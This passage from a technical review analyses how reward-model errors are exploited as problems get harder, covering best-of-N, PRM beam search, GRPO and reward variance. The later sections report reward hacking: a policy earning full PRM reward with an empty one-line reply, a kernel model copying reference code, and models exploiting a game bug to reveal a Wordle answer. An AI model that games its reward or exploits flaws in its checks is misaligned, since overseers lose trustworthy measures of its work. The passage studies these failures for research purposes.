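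The rule is likely to be least reliable on very hard problems. It needs at least 32 samples, but at a pass rate of 2% there is a 52% chance that none of the first 32 answers is correct, in which case both curves would describe wrong answers.

The score statistics for one policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, allow a rough comparison between GSM8K's school problems and the harder competition problems in MATH. For each dataset, the table gives the pairwise accuracy calculated from these statistics, assuming normally distributed scores, and the ratio of the spread of wrong answers' scores to that of correct answers' scores.

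| Reward model | Implied pairwise accuracy, GSM8K | Implied pairwise accuracy, MATH | Spread ratio, GSM8K | Spread ratio, MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | 81% | 67% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 84% | 72% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 88% | 78% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 87% | 79% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
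| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 89% | 79% | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Implied pairwise accuracy is 4 to 14 points lower on MATH for all six reward models, so they separate correct from wrong answers less well on the harder set. But the spread ratio is also lower on MATH for five of the six. Because the larger spread of wrong answers makes accuracy fall at large N, the theory does not predict that extra samples will reduce accuracy more on MATH. The comparison is only suggestive, since these figures summarise many problems and the two collections differ in more than difficulty.

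### Searching step by step

A process reward model (PRM) can guide a search while the policy is still generating its answer, which gives the PRM's errors more chances to affect the result. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared such a search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now several generations old, as the policy.

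The problems were sorted into five equal groups of about 100 by the policy's pass rate over 2,048 sampled answers per problem. These groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's own difficulty levels did. Grouping the problems by the PRM's average score instead gave similar results over much of the range of compute budgets, so the PRM's scores roughly indicated which problems were hard for this policy.

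Beam search starts by sampling N first steps. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best quarter and samples four continuations of each, which brings the number back to N. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Snell and colleagues used budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. For both beam search and best-of-N, they added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

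On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress. The two methods performed about equally overall at large budgets, so a comparison that ignored difficulty would have hidden these differences.

Snell and colleagues suspect that the search exploited the PRM's errors. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others had only one or two steps. They argue that a PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger optimisation mainly amplifies its remaining errors. Guidance from the PRM helps more when the policy rarely finds a correct solution on its own.

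A few overrated solutions can come to dominate a beam search. Suppose 60 of 64 partial solutions to an easy problem are sound, and the other four are flawed but score two standard deviations higher on average. After the first cut to 16, the flawed share rises from 6% to 22%. If the PRM keeps overrating the flaw, the share reaches 68% after the second cut. Best-of-N doesn't cut partial solutions, and when it adds up scores by final answer, the 60 sound solutions would easily outweigh the four flawed ones.

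The same kind of selection can help when good partial solutions are rare. If only two of 64 partial solutions can lead to a correct answer, and those two score one standard deviation higher on average, each has a 61% chance of passing the first round of selection, compared with 25% under random selection. On the hardest problems, there may be no promising partial solution to keep.

As in best-of-N, only the order of the scores determines which partial solutions are kept, so overrating all of them by the same amount would not change the selection. The selection can get worse when the reward model overrates some partial solutions more than others, which an average calibration error does not show.

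Snell and colleagues tested a version that simulated up to three more steps before scoring each partial solution, but it generally did worse than the other methods for the same amount of computation. Each simulation used part of the budget and left fewer solutions to choose from, which weakens the result as evidence of exploitation.

Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and found that best-of-N sampling from their PaLM 2 model could easily exploit it, even without beam search. They suspect this happened because the two models' solutions differed, so they switched to labels based on their own model's success rates.

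### False successes after many attempts

Retrying until an answer passes a check also selects for errors, even if the check is a fixed rule. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied this using a program that compares final answers with an answer key. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight responses to each mathematics problem, and the researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed to pass.

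Three people with doctorates in mathematics then checked 100 passing responses from each group, without knowing which group a response came from. Two language models judged 1,000 from each group. The table shows the share of passing responses that each evaluator rejected.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
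| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 responses per group, chance could easily explain the difference between 28% and 35%, but probably not the difference between 28% and 49%. The language models rejected far fewer responses but showed the same trend.

All of these responses matched the answer key, so the percentages do not measure how often the final answer was wrong. The language-model judges were told to require sound reasoning as well as a correct conclusion, and the paper's examples include responses to one problem that reach the right number through nonsensical reasoning. The key for that problem was also incomplete, giving only one of the two values the question asked for. The trend is consistent with *ProcessBench*, where flawed reasoning behind correct final answers was much more common on olympiad problems than on school problems. These flaws would matter more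 to a student learning a method than to someone who needs only the final number.

Rao and colleagues attribute the trend to correct answers becoming rarer, and they assume that the check accepts a constant share of flawed responses.

Their audit results could occur even if the check were no less reliable on hard problems. Suppose half of all responses passed in the first group and one in six in the last. False passes would then fall from 14% of all responses to about 8%, and genuine successes from 36% to about 8%.

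The number of attempts is also a noisy measure of difficulty. A problem with a 50% pass rate has a one in 16 chance of going unsolved in the first four attempts and landing in the hardest group. This mixing would make the effect of difficulty look smaller than it is when the groups are compared.

In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues tested wrong answers more directly. They replaced 20% of the answer keys with 0 and counted how often a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer matching the false key. It did so on 4.3% of the corrupted problems with two attempts and on 28.1% with 16. But the extra attempts also found more useful training examples, and after four rounds of training the policy that used 16 attempts was 19.1% accurate, compared with 12.7% for the one that used two.

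### Repeated attempts in programming

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that pass a limited set of tests but contain bugs. The limited tests came from HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks. The researchers used HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests, to decide whether a program was correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so a solution that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed them.

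The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the policy soon passes the easy tasks and later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. Each new attempt at a given task has the same chance of being correct as the last.

A hypothetical set of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones illustrates this. The policy writes a correct program 70% of the time on easy tasks and 1% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and 10% of buggy ones. The policy tries each task until a program passes or it reaches the limit. The score in the last column is one point for each correct program minus four points for each buggy one.

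| Attempts allowed | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs accepted | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | 4 | 39 |
| 2 | 71 | 7 | 44 |
| 3 | 76 | 9 | 42 |
| Unlimited | 79 | 21 | −7 |

The tests are equally strict on easy and hard tasks, but with unlimited attempts, 18 of the 21 buggy programs are for hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the harm from a buggy program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they analysed. The false positive rate rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

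Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker policies were more likely to be wrong than those from stronger policies. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of this difference. If half of a weak policy's passing programs are correct, no number of attempts can raise its accuracy above 50%, and a stronger policy that is right 60% of the time will beat it with a single attempt.

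This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that mistakes by strong policies are harder to detect, because the two studies measure different shares. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, the verifier accepted 32% of a weak policy's wrong answers and 83% of a strong policy's. Suppose it also accepts 80% of the correct answers from both, and that the weak policy is right 30% of the time and the strong one 90%. Then 48% of the weak policy's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the strong policy's, because the strong policy makes far fewer mistakes.

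### Losses on easy problems, false successes on hard ones

Snell and colleagues found that stronger search did harm on easy problems, while the audit by Rao and colleagues and the programming results showed more false successes on hard ones. These findings are compatible because accuracy starts high on easy problems and can fall a long way, whereas on hard problems it starts low and has little room to fall, even if most of the answers that look successful are wrong. In the earlier example with normal distributions, accuracy fell by more percentage points on the easy problem as N grew, but at least 88% of the winning answers on the hard problem were wrong at every N.

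The data support each half of this explanation separately. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, beam search lost accuracy only on the two easiest groups, and in Rao and colleagues' audit, the share of flawed successes rose with the number of attempts. None of these experiments measured both effects on the same problems with the same scorer. Snell and colleagues used a PRM, while the checks in the other two studies were an answer key and a set of tests, whose results a policy can't change with fluent writing. The audit also counted flawed reasoning as wrong, while the search experiment judged only the final answer.

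The explanation also does not establish why beam search failed on easy problems. A large drop was possible because there were many correct answers to lose, but something must still have caused the search to discard them. Snell and colleagues' examples of repetitive and very short solutions suggest that PRM errors caused this, but they do not show how much of the drop was due to those errors.

The lack of progress on the hardest group doesn't show whether the PRM's errors were being exploited. Accuracy near zero cannot fall much further, but the PRM's scores for the selected answers could still rise with the budget. Comparing those scores with accuracy would show whether they did.

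Yano and colleagues already have most of what is needed to test directly whether selection exploits a reward model's errors more on hard problems. The public collection has 10,000 answers per problem that can be marked correct or wrong, and they scored those answers with six reward models. Researchers could group the problems by pass rate and, for each group, plot the accuracy and scores of the highest-scoring answers as N grows. They would have to convert the scores to probabilities with a curve fitted on single answers and keep that curve fixed. If the gap between predicted and actual accuracy grew faster with N on the hard problems, selection would be exploiting the reward model's errors more there, even if accuracy itself fell further on the easy ones.

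## Reinforcement learning against reward models on hard problems

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the policy, so a kind of response that the reward model overrates at one step becomes more common at the next. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update depends on differences in reward among responses to the same prompt. Difficulty affects this update directly because a group of responses to a hard problem often contains no correct one.

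### Groups without a correct answer

The table shows the probability that all eight independent answers in a group are wrong, which is $(1-p)^8$ at a pass rate of $p$.

| Pass rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Some right, some wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 2% | 85% | 0% | 15% |

When every answer in a group is wrong, scoring against an answer key gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a learned reward model still changes the policy because it ranks the wrong answers against each other. At a pass rate of 5%, two-thirds of groups contain only wrong answers.

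Groups in which every answer is wrong can be more common than a training set's average pass rate suggests. In one run on hard problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor report that 22% of the policy's answers were right over the last ten steps. If every problem had a pass rate near 20%, about 17% of groups would be all wrong. The actual share during training was 42% to 51%, because the set mixed nearly impossible problems with others that the policy solved fairly often.

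Ranking wrong answers can help the policy find its first correct one. A solution with an error only in its last line is closer to success than one based on a misreading of the question, so rewarding it more may move the policy toward a correct answer. But the scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to correctness. Random differences mostly cancel over many groups and only slow training, while systematic ones, such as a bias toward long solutions, push the policy in the same direction in every group where all the answers are wrong.

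The original form of GRPO makes small differences count for more, because it divides each response's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If $k$ of $n$ responses share a high reward and the rest share a low one, each of the $k$ responses gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$, regardless of the gap between the two rewards. With an answer key that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65. If all eight answers are wrong and a reward model scores one of them 0.14 and the others 0.10, the higher-scoring answer also gets 2.65. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the correct answer would get 0.875 and the wrong one 0.035, which is 25 times smaller. Agnihotri and Kapoor's variant omits this division, so their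 results provide little evidence about how a learned reward model behaves under the original formula.

### Rare successes and equally rare mistakes

Hard problems also change what a policy learns from a mistake that the reward model always overrates. Many training runs maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy that maximises this objective for a prompt has a simple form:

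$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Two responses with the same reward keep their starting ratio of probabilities.

Suppose that correct answers score 0.9, that 1% of a policy's answers to every problem are wrong but also score 0.9, and that all other wrong answers score close to zero. After training with a small penalty, the policy gives almost only answers that score 0.9.

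| Pass rate before training | Accuracy after training | Average reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.9 |

Accuracy rises in every row, so training helps even on the hardest problem. But the reward is eight points below accuracy in the first row and 81 points above it in the last, even though the reward model makes the same mistake equally often on all four problems. The same arithmetic determines the share of accepted answers that are correct.

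Real training runs stop long before this optimum. The example also treats each problem separately, whereas a language model uses the same weights for all problems, so a habit that earns reward on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Finally, the example assumes that the overrated mistake is equally common at every difficulty, which nobody has measured.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor basis for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores vary across a policy's likely responses to a prompt. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives correct answers 0.501 and wrong ones 0.500 has perfect accuracy but almost no variance.

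They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used in training. When the variance is low, the gradient that drives learning is close to zero and can grow only slowly.

When an answer key gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.02 at 2%. Other things being equal, the theorem's minimum training time is 2.3 times as long at 2% as at 50%. The actual slowdown could be much larger, since the theorem only gives a lower limit on training time.

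Another theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate model scores a single good response far above all others and misranks the rest. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with general chat prompts. The reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale.

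The squeezed version had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The five trained models ranked the policy's own responses correctly only 59% to 66% of the time, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is not a general result, because the researchers built one of the few reward models in the comparison to combine high accuracy with low variance. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models than under ArmoRM's own scores, and could fall.

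High reward variance does not help if it comes from errors. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise accordingly.

None of these experiments varied difficulty, but reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that gives widely different scores to a strong policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to a weak policy's failures. The weak policy would then learn slowly on the problems that are too hard for it. Dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation would make the updates larger, but it would also amplify noise in the scores by the same factor.

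### One reward model on mixed and on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment provides the most detailed record of a learned reward model's accuracy and calibration during training on hard problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with rewards from the decision model described earlier, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They calibrated the decision model on 1,024 labelled answers that four other language models had given to MATH problems, and then left the calibration unchanged.

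The main run used 5,584 MATH training problems from levels 3 to 5 and lasted 100 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with an answer key, with random rewards and with a softmax judge, which is the decision model's underlying 27-billion-parameter language model without the trained output layer. The comparison with random rewards matters because Qwen models have improved at mathematics in other studies even when the reward carried no information.

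A separate set of runs used only the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. These runs lasted 50 steps and did not include random rewards or the softmax judge. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with four answers per problem.

| Reward | Full set, 50 steps | Full set, 100 steps | Hard set, 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
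| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | – |
| Softmax judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | – |
| Decision model | 73.9% | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus credit for steps | – | – | 75.7% |

On the full set, the decision model did as well as the answer key. Training against it raised the policy's score by 4.65 points (95% interval 3.0 to 6.55), while random rewards raised it by only 0.65. The decision model's 1.3-point lead over the softmax judge is within the noise. The gain was larger on harder test problems, at 6.9 points on level 5 compared with 2.6 on levels 1 to 3. The answer key produced the same pattern. The untrained policy already solved 88% of the easier problems, which left less room to improve.

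The policy did not appear to exploit the decision model in this run. The average reward stayed four to six points below true accuracy for all 100 steps. Answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, which could be a sign of exploitation, since some reward models score longer answers higher. But the policy trained with the answer key also lengthened its answers, to 1,049 tokens, so longer reasoning probably helped it solve problems.

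The reward model still made many ranking mistakes when correct answers were rare. In groups with exactly one correct answer out of eight, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge and 12.5% by chance. In the other 41%, training reinforced a wrong answer most strongly. Training still worked despite these errors, partly because a correct answer ranked second in its group usually still gets a positive advantage.

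### Why the scores became too high on the hard set

On the hard set, the decision model's average score was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17, a difference of 0.11. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was also 0.11, so the scores must have been too high across almost their entire range. On the full set, the ECE was 0.074.

The estimates were slightly too low on the full set and clearly too high on the hard set. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. That share is higher than on the hard set and lower than on the full set, where the untrained policy got at least four of its eight answers right on more than two-thirds of the problems. The correction for a changed share of correct answers therefore predicts both errors. It does not predict the fall in AUROC from 0.956 to 0.89, so the decision model probably also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

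Training on the hard set raised MATH-500 accuracy by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 3.8. Some of this gain could come from training itself rather than the rewards, since there was no random-reward run on the hard set, although random rewards produced no gain after 50 steps on the full set. The smaller gain on the hard set is not evidence that difficulty made training less effective. After 50 steps with the decision model, the policy trained on the full set scored 73.9% and the one trained on the hard set scored 74.1%, and a second evaluation of the full-set policy gave 74.85%.

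The more relevant comparison is with the policy trained with the answer key. On the hard set, the policy trained with the decision model finished 1.2 points behind it, with an interval from 2.9 points behind to 0.5 ahead. Over the last ten steps, the decision-model policy got 19.6% of answers right on the training problems, compared with 23.0% for the answer-key policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor interpret this as a real shortfall and attribute it to overconfidence.

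Overconfidence seems unlikely to be the main cause, because GRPO cancels any overestimate that all eight answers share. A more plausible cause is the narrow margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, while the answer key gives 1 and 0. By Razin and colleagues' argument, a model should learn more slowly from rewards that are closer together.

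Much of that compression was deliberate. On the hard set, Agnihotri and Kapoor changed the reward to give credit for sound steps:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + (1 - r_{\text{out}}) \times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$$

$r_{\text{out}}$ is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct, and progress is the expected share of steps before the first mistake. A solution whose final answer is certainly wrong but which has no mistakes in the first half of its steps gets a reward of 0.25. The average of 0.28 is for $r_{\text{out}}$ alone, and the average reward including step credit was about 0.46. A run on the hard set with $r_{\text{out}}$ as the only reward would show how much of the shortfall comes from step credit and how much from the decision model's errors.

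Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. When they did this for programming answers outside the training data, the ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.090. The same step would probably correct the average score on hard mathematics. It may help learning less, because it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that ranks first would still rank first.

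### Credit for a good start

The step credit depends on whether the decision model can find the step where a solution goes wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked this on 800 failed answers to the hard problems. They cut each answer just before the step the model flagged and had the untrained policy finish it four times, then repeated this with the flagged step included. If the flagged step contains the mistake, including it should make success less likely.

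| Step chosen by | Success when restarting before the step | Success when restarting after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model | 13.3% | 6.9% |
| Softmax judge | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% |

Including the step flagged by the decision model halved the success rate, while including a random step made no real difference. The decision model therefore provides useful information about wrong answers. But the test concerns where mistakes occur within single answers, so it does not establish that an answer with a higher progress score is better to reinforce.

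Adding the step credit to the answer key tests that more directly, because the step credit is then the only signal in groups where every answer is wrong. The resulting policy scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone (interval for the difference: −1.3 to +2.1 points). On the training problems it scored slightly lower, at 21.6% compared with 23.0%. On AIME it beat the untrained policy by a statistically significant margin and the answer key alone did not, but the two trained policies did not differ significantly from each other. Giving partial credit in nearly half of all groups did no visible harm, but these results don't establish that it helps.

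A policy could exploit this kind of credit by padding its solutions. If the first mistake is in step 3 of 6, progress is 0.33. Adding six trivial but correct steps at the start would move the mistake to step 9 of 12 and raise progress to 0.67 without bringing the solution closer to the answer. In the run without the answer key, however, longer wrong answers tended to get lower rewards, with a correlation of −0.48, and average length on MATH-500 was 833 tokens, almost the same as before training.

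This and the steady share of wrong answers that the decision model accepted are reasonable evidence against reward hacking in the hard-set run. But the run was short, with 50 steps of 256 answers each, and accuracy on the training problems was still rising when the run ended. Counting wrong answers scored above 0.5 would also miss a policy whose wrong answers' scores rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

The experiment has other limits. Each result comes from a single training run, and all the problems are mathematical. The reward model has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak policies' mistakes are easier to spot. A policy closer in ability to its reward model might find errors in it that Qwen3-1.7B could not. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not train a policy with a Bradley–Terry model or with a judge that writes out its reasoning. They also work for the company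 that built the decision model.

### High rewards for a policy that solves almost nothing

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, obtained a very different result with process reward models (PRMs). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using only a PRM's score as the reward. One run used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. The other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for incorrect steps, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

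| Reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy on the training problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | To 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Skywork model, nearly all of the rise in reward reflected a wider gap between score and truth. The score is meant to be a probability of success, and its final value was off by about 0.8. This is clearly overoptimization, but the run may not meet the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* because accuracy had so little room to fall.

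With the Qwen model, the policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that penalises only mistakes gives it full marks. The choice of reward is as much at fault as the PRM's judgement. Under the criterion used for Agnihotri and Kapoor's decision model, a missing final answer counts as incorrect, so a reply without one should earn little reward.

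Difficult problems could plausibly push the policy toward empty replies. At a pass rate of 3%, 78% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, so the PRM would mostly be ranking failures. An attempt at an AIME problem also risks a low score at every step, which an empty reply avoids. On school problems, a correct solution could score almost as high as an empty reply, so the policy would gain less by returning one.

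But Tiwari and colleagues did not run the same training on easy problems. The empty reply would presumably get full marks there too, and the policy might have found it just as quickly. Sun and colleagues trained policies with a PRM on MATH problems and saw no comparable collapse, but they used other models and, on easy problems, combined the PRM with an answer key. The AIME runs show that a policy can drive a PRM's score close to its maximum while solving almost nothing, but not whether the same would happen on easier problems.

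### Changing only the difficulty

A direct test would train the same policy against the same learned reward model on easy problems and on hard ones, use the same number of steps for each, and record true accuracy throughout. A literature search found no published experiment of this kind. In the closest match, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that easier training problems reduced reward hacking, but their reward came from program tests that the policy could overwrite, not from a learned model.

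Other evidence on difficulty is less direct. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained language models to write GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The reward depended on whether a kernel gave correct results and how fast it ran compared with a reference version in the PyTorch library. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference code or called it from its own program instead of writing a kernel.

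Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking typically appears when a task exceeds a model's ability. If no genuine kernel works, copied kernels are likely to be the only responses with a positive reward, and dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation reinforces them strongly. In their groups of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.9, whether it is genuine or copied, compared with 1 for each success when half the responses succeed equally well.

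Their scoring formula adds to the incentive to copy the reference. A correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference. A disguised copy would run at about the same speed as the reference and earn about 1.3, while a genuine kernel at half that speed earns 0.8. Even a model that can write working kernels would therefore score higher by copying than by writing a kernel slower than the reference.

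The researchers switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model, and still saw some hacking. On tasks that required combining several operations, the model combined the trivial ones and left the computationally heavy one to PyTorch. The researchers tried to stop this with strict rules that gave such responses no reward. The report gives no hacking rates for either model, and switching models changed much more than how hard the tasks were relative to the model's ability, so the report's explanation is plausible but untested.

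Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied difficulty on its own, but they tested finished models without training them further. Five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played three puzzle games with access to a file system. The researchers had hidden the solution in one file and left an exploitable bug in the game's source code, so that a program could detect cheating. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by raising the disks from three to seven, and the sliding 15-puzzle by shuffling it more.

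Cheating became more common with difficulty for most models and games, though each model played each game only ten times per level, so individual rates are imprecise. In one hard Wordle game, a model read the source code and found that the program filled up short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to submit a single letter to reveal the rest. Harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi take longer, from at least seven moves with three disks to at least 127 with seven, so a model has more chances to come across the bug. Length cannot explain the increase in Wordle, where harder games allow fewer guesses.

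Cheating in these games also differs from exploiting a reward model. Roth and colleagues quote reasoning in which models recognise a bug and decide to use it. A policy in training can exploit a reward model without recognising the flaw, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores well. However, an agent that looks for shortcuts when a task is hard could produce the high-scoring wrong answers that training then makes more common.
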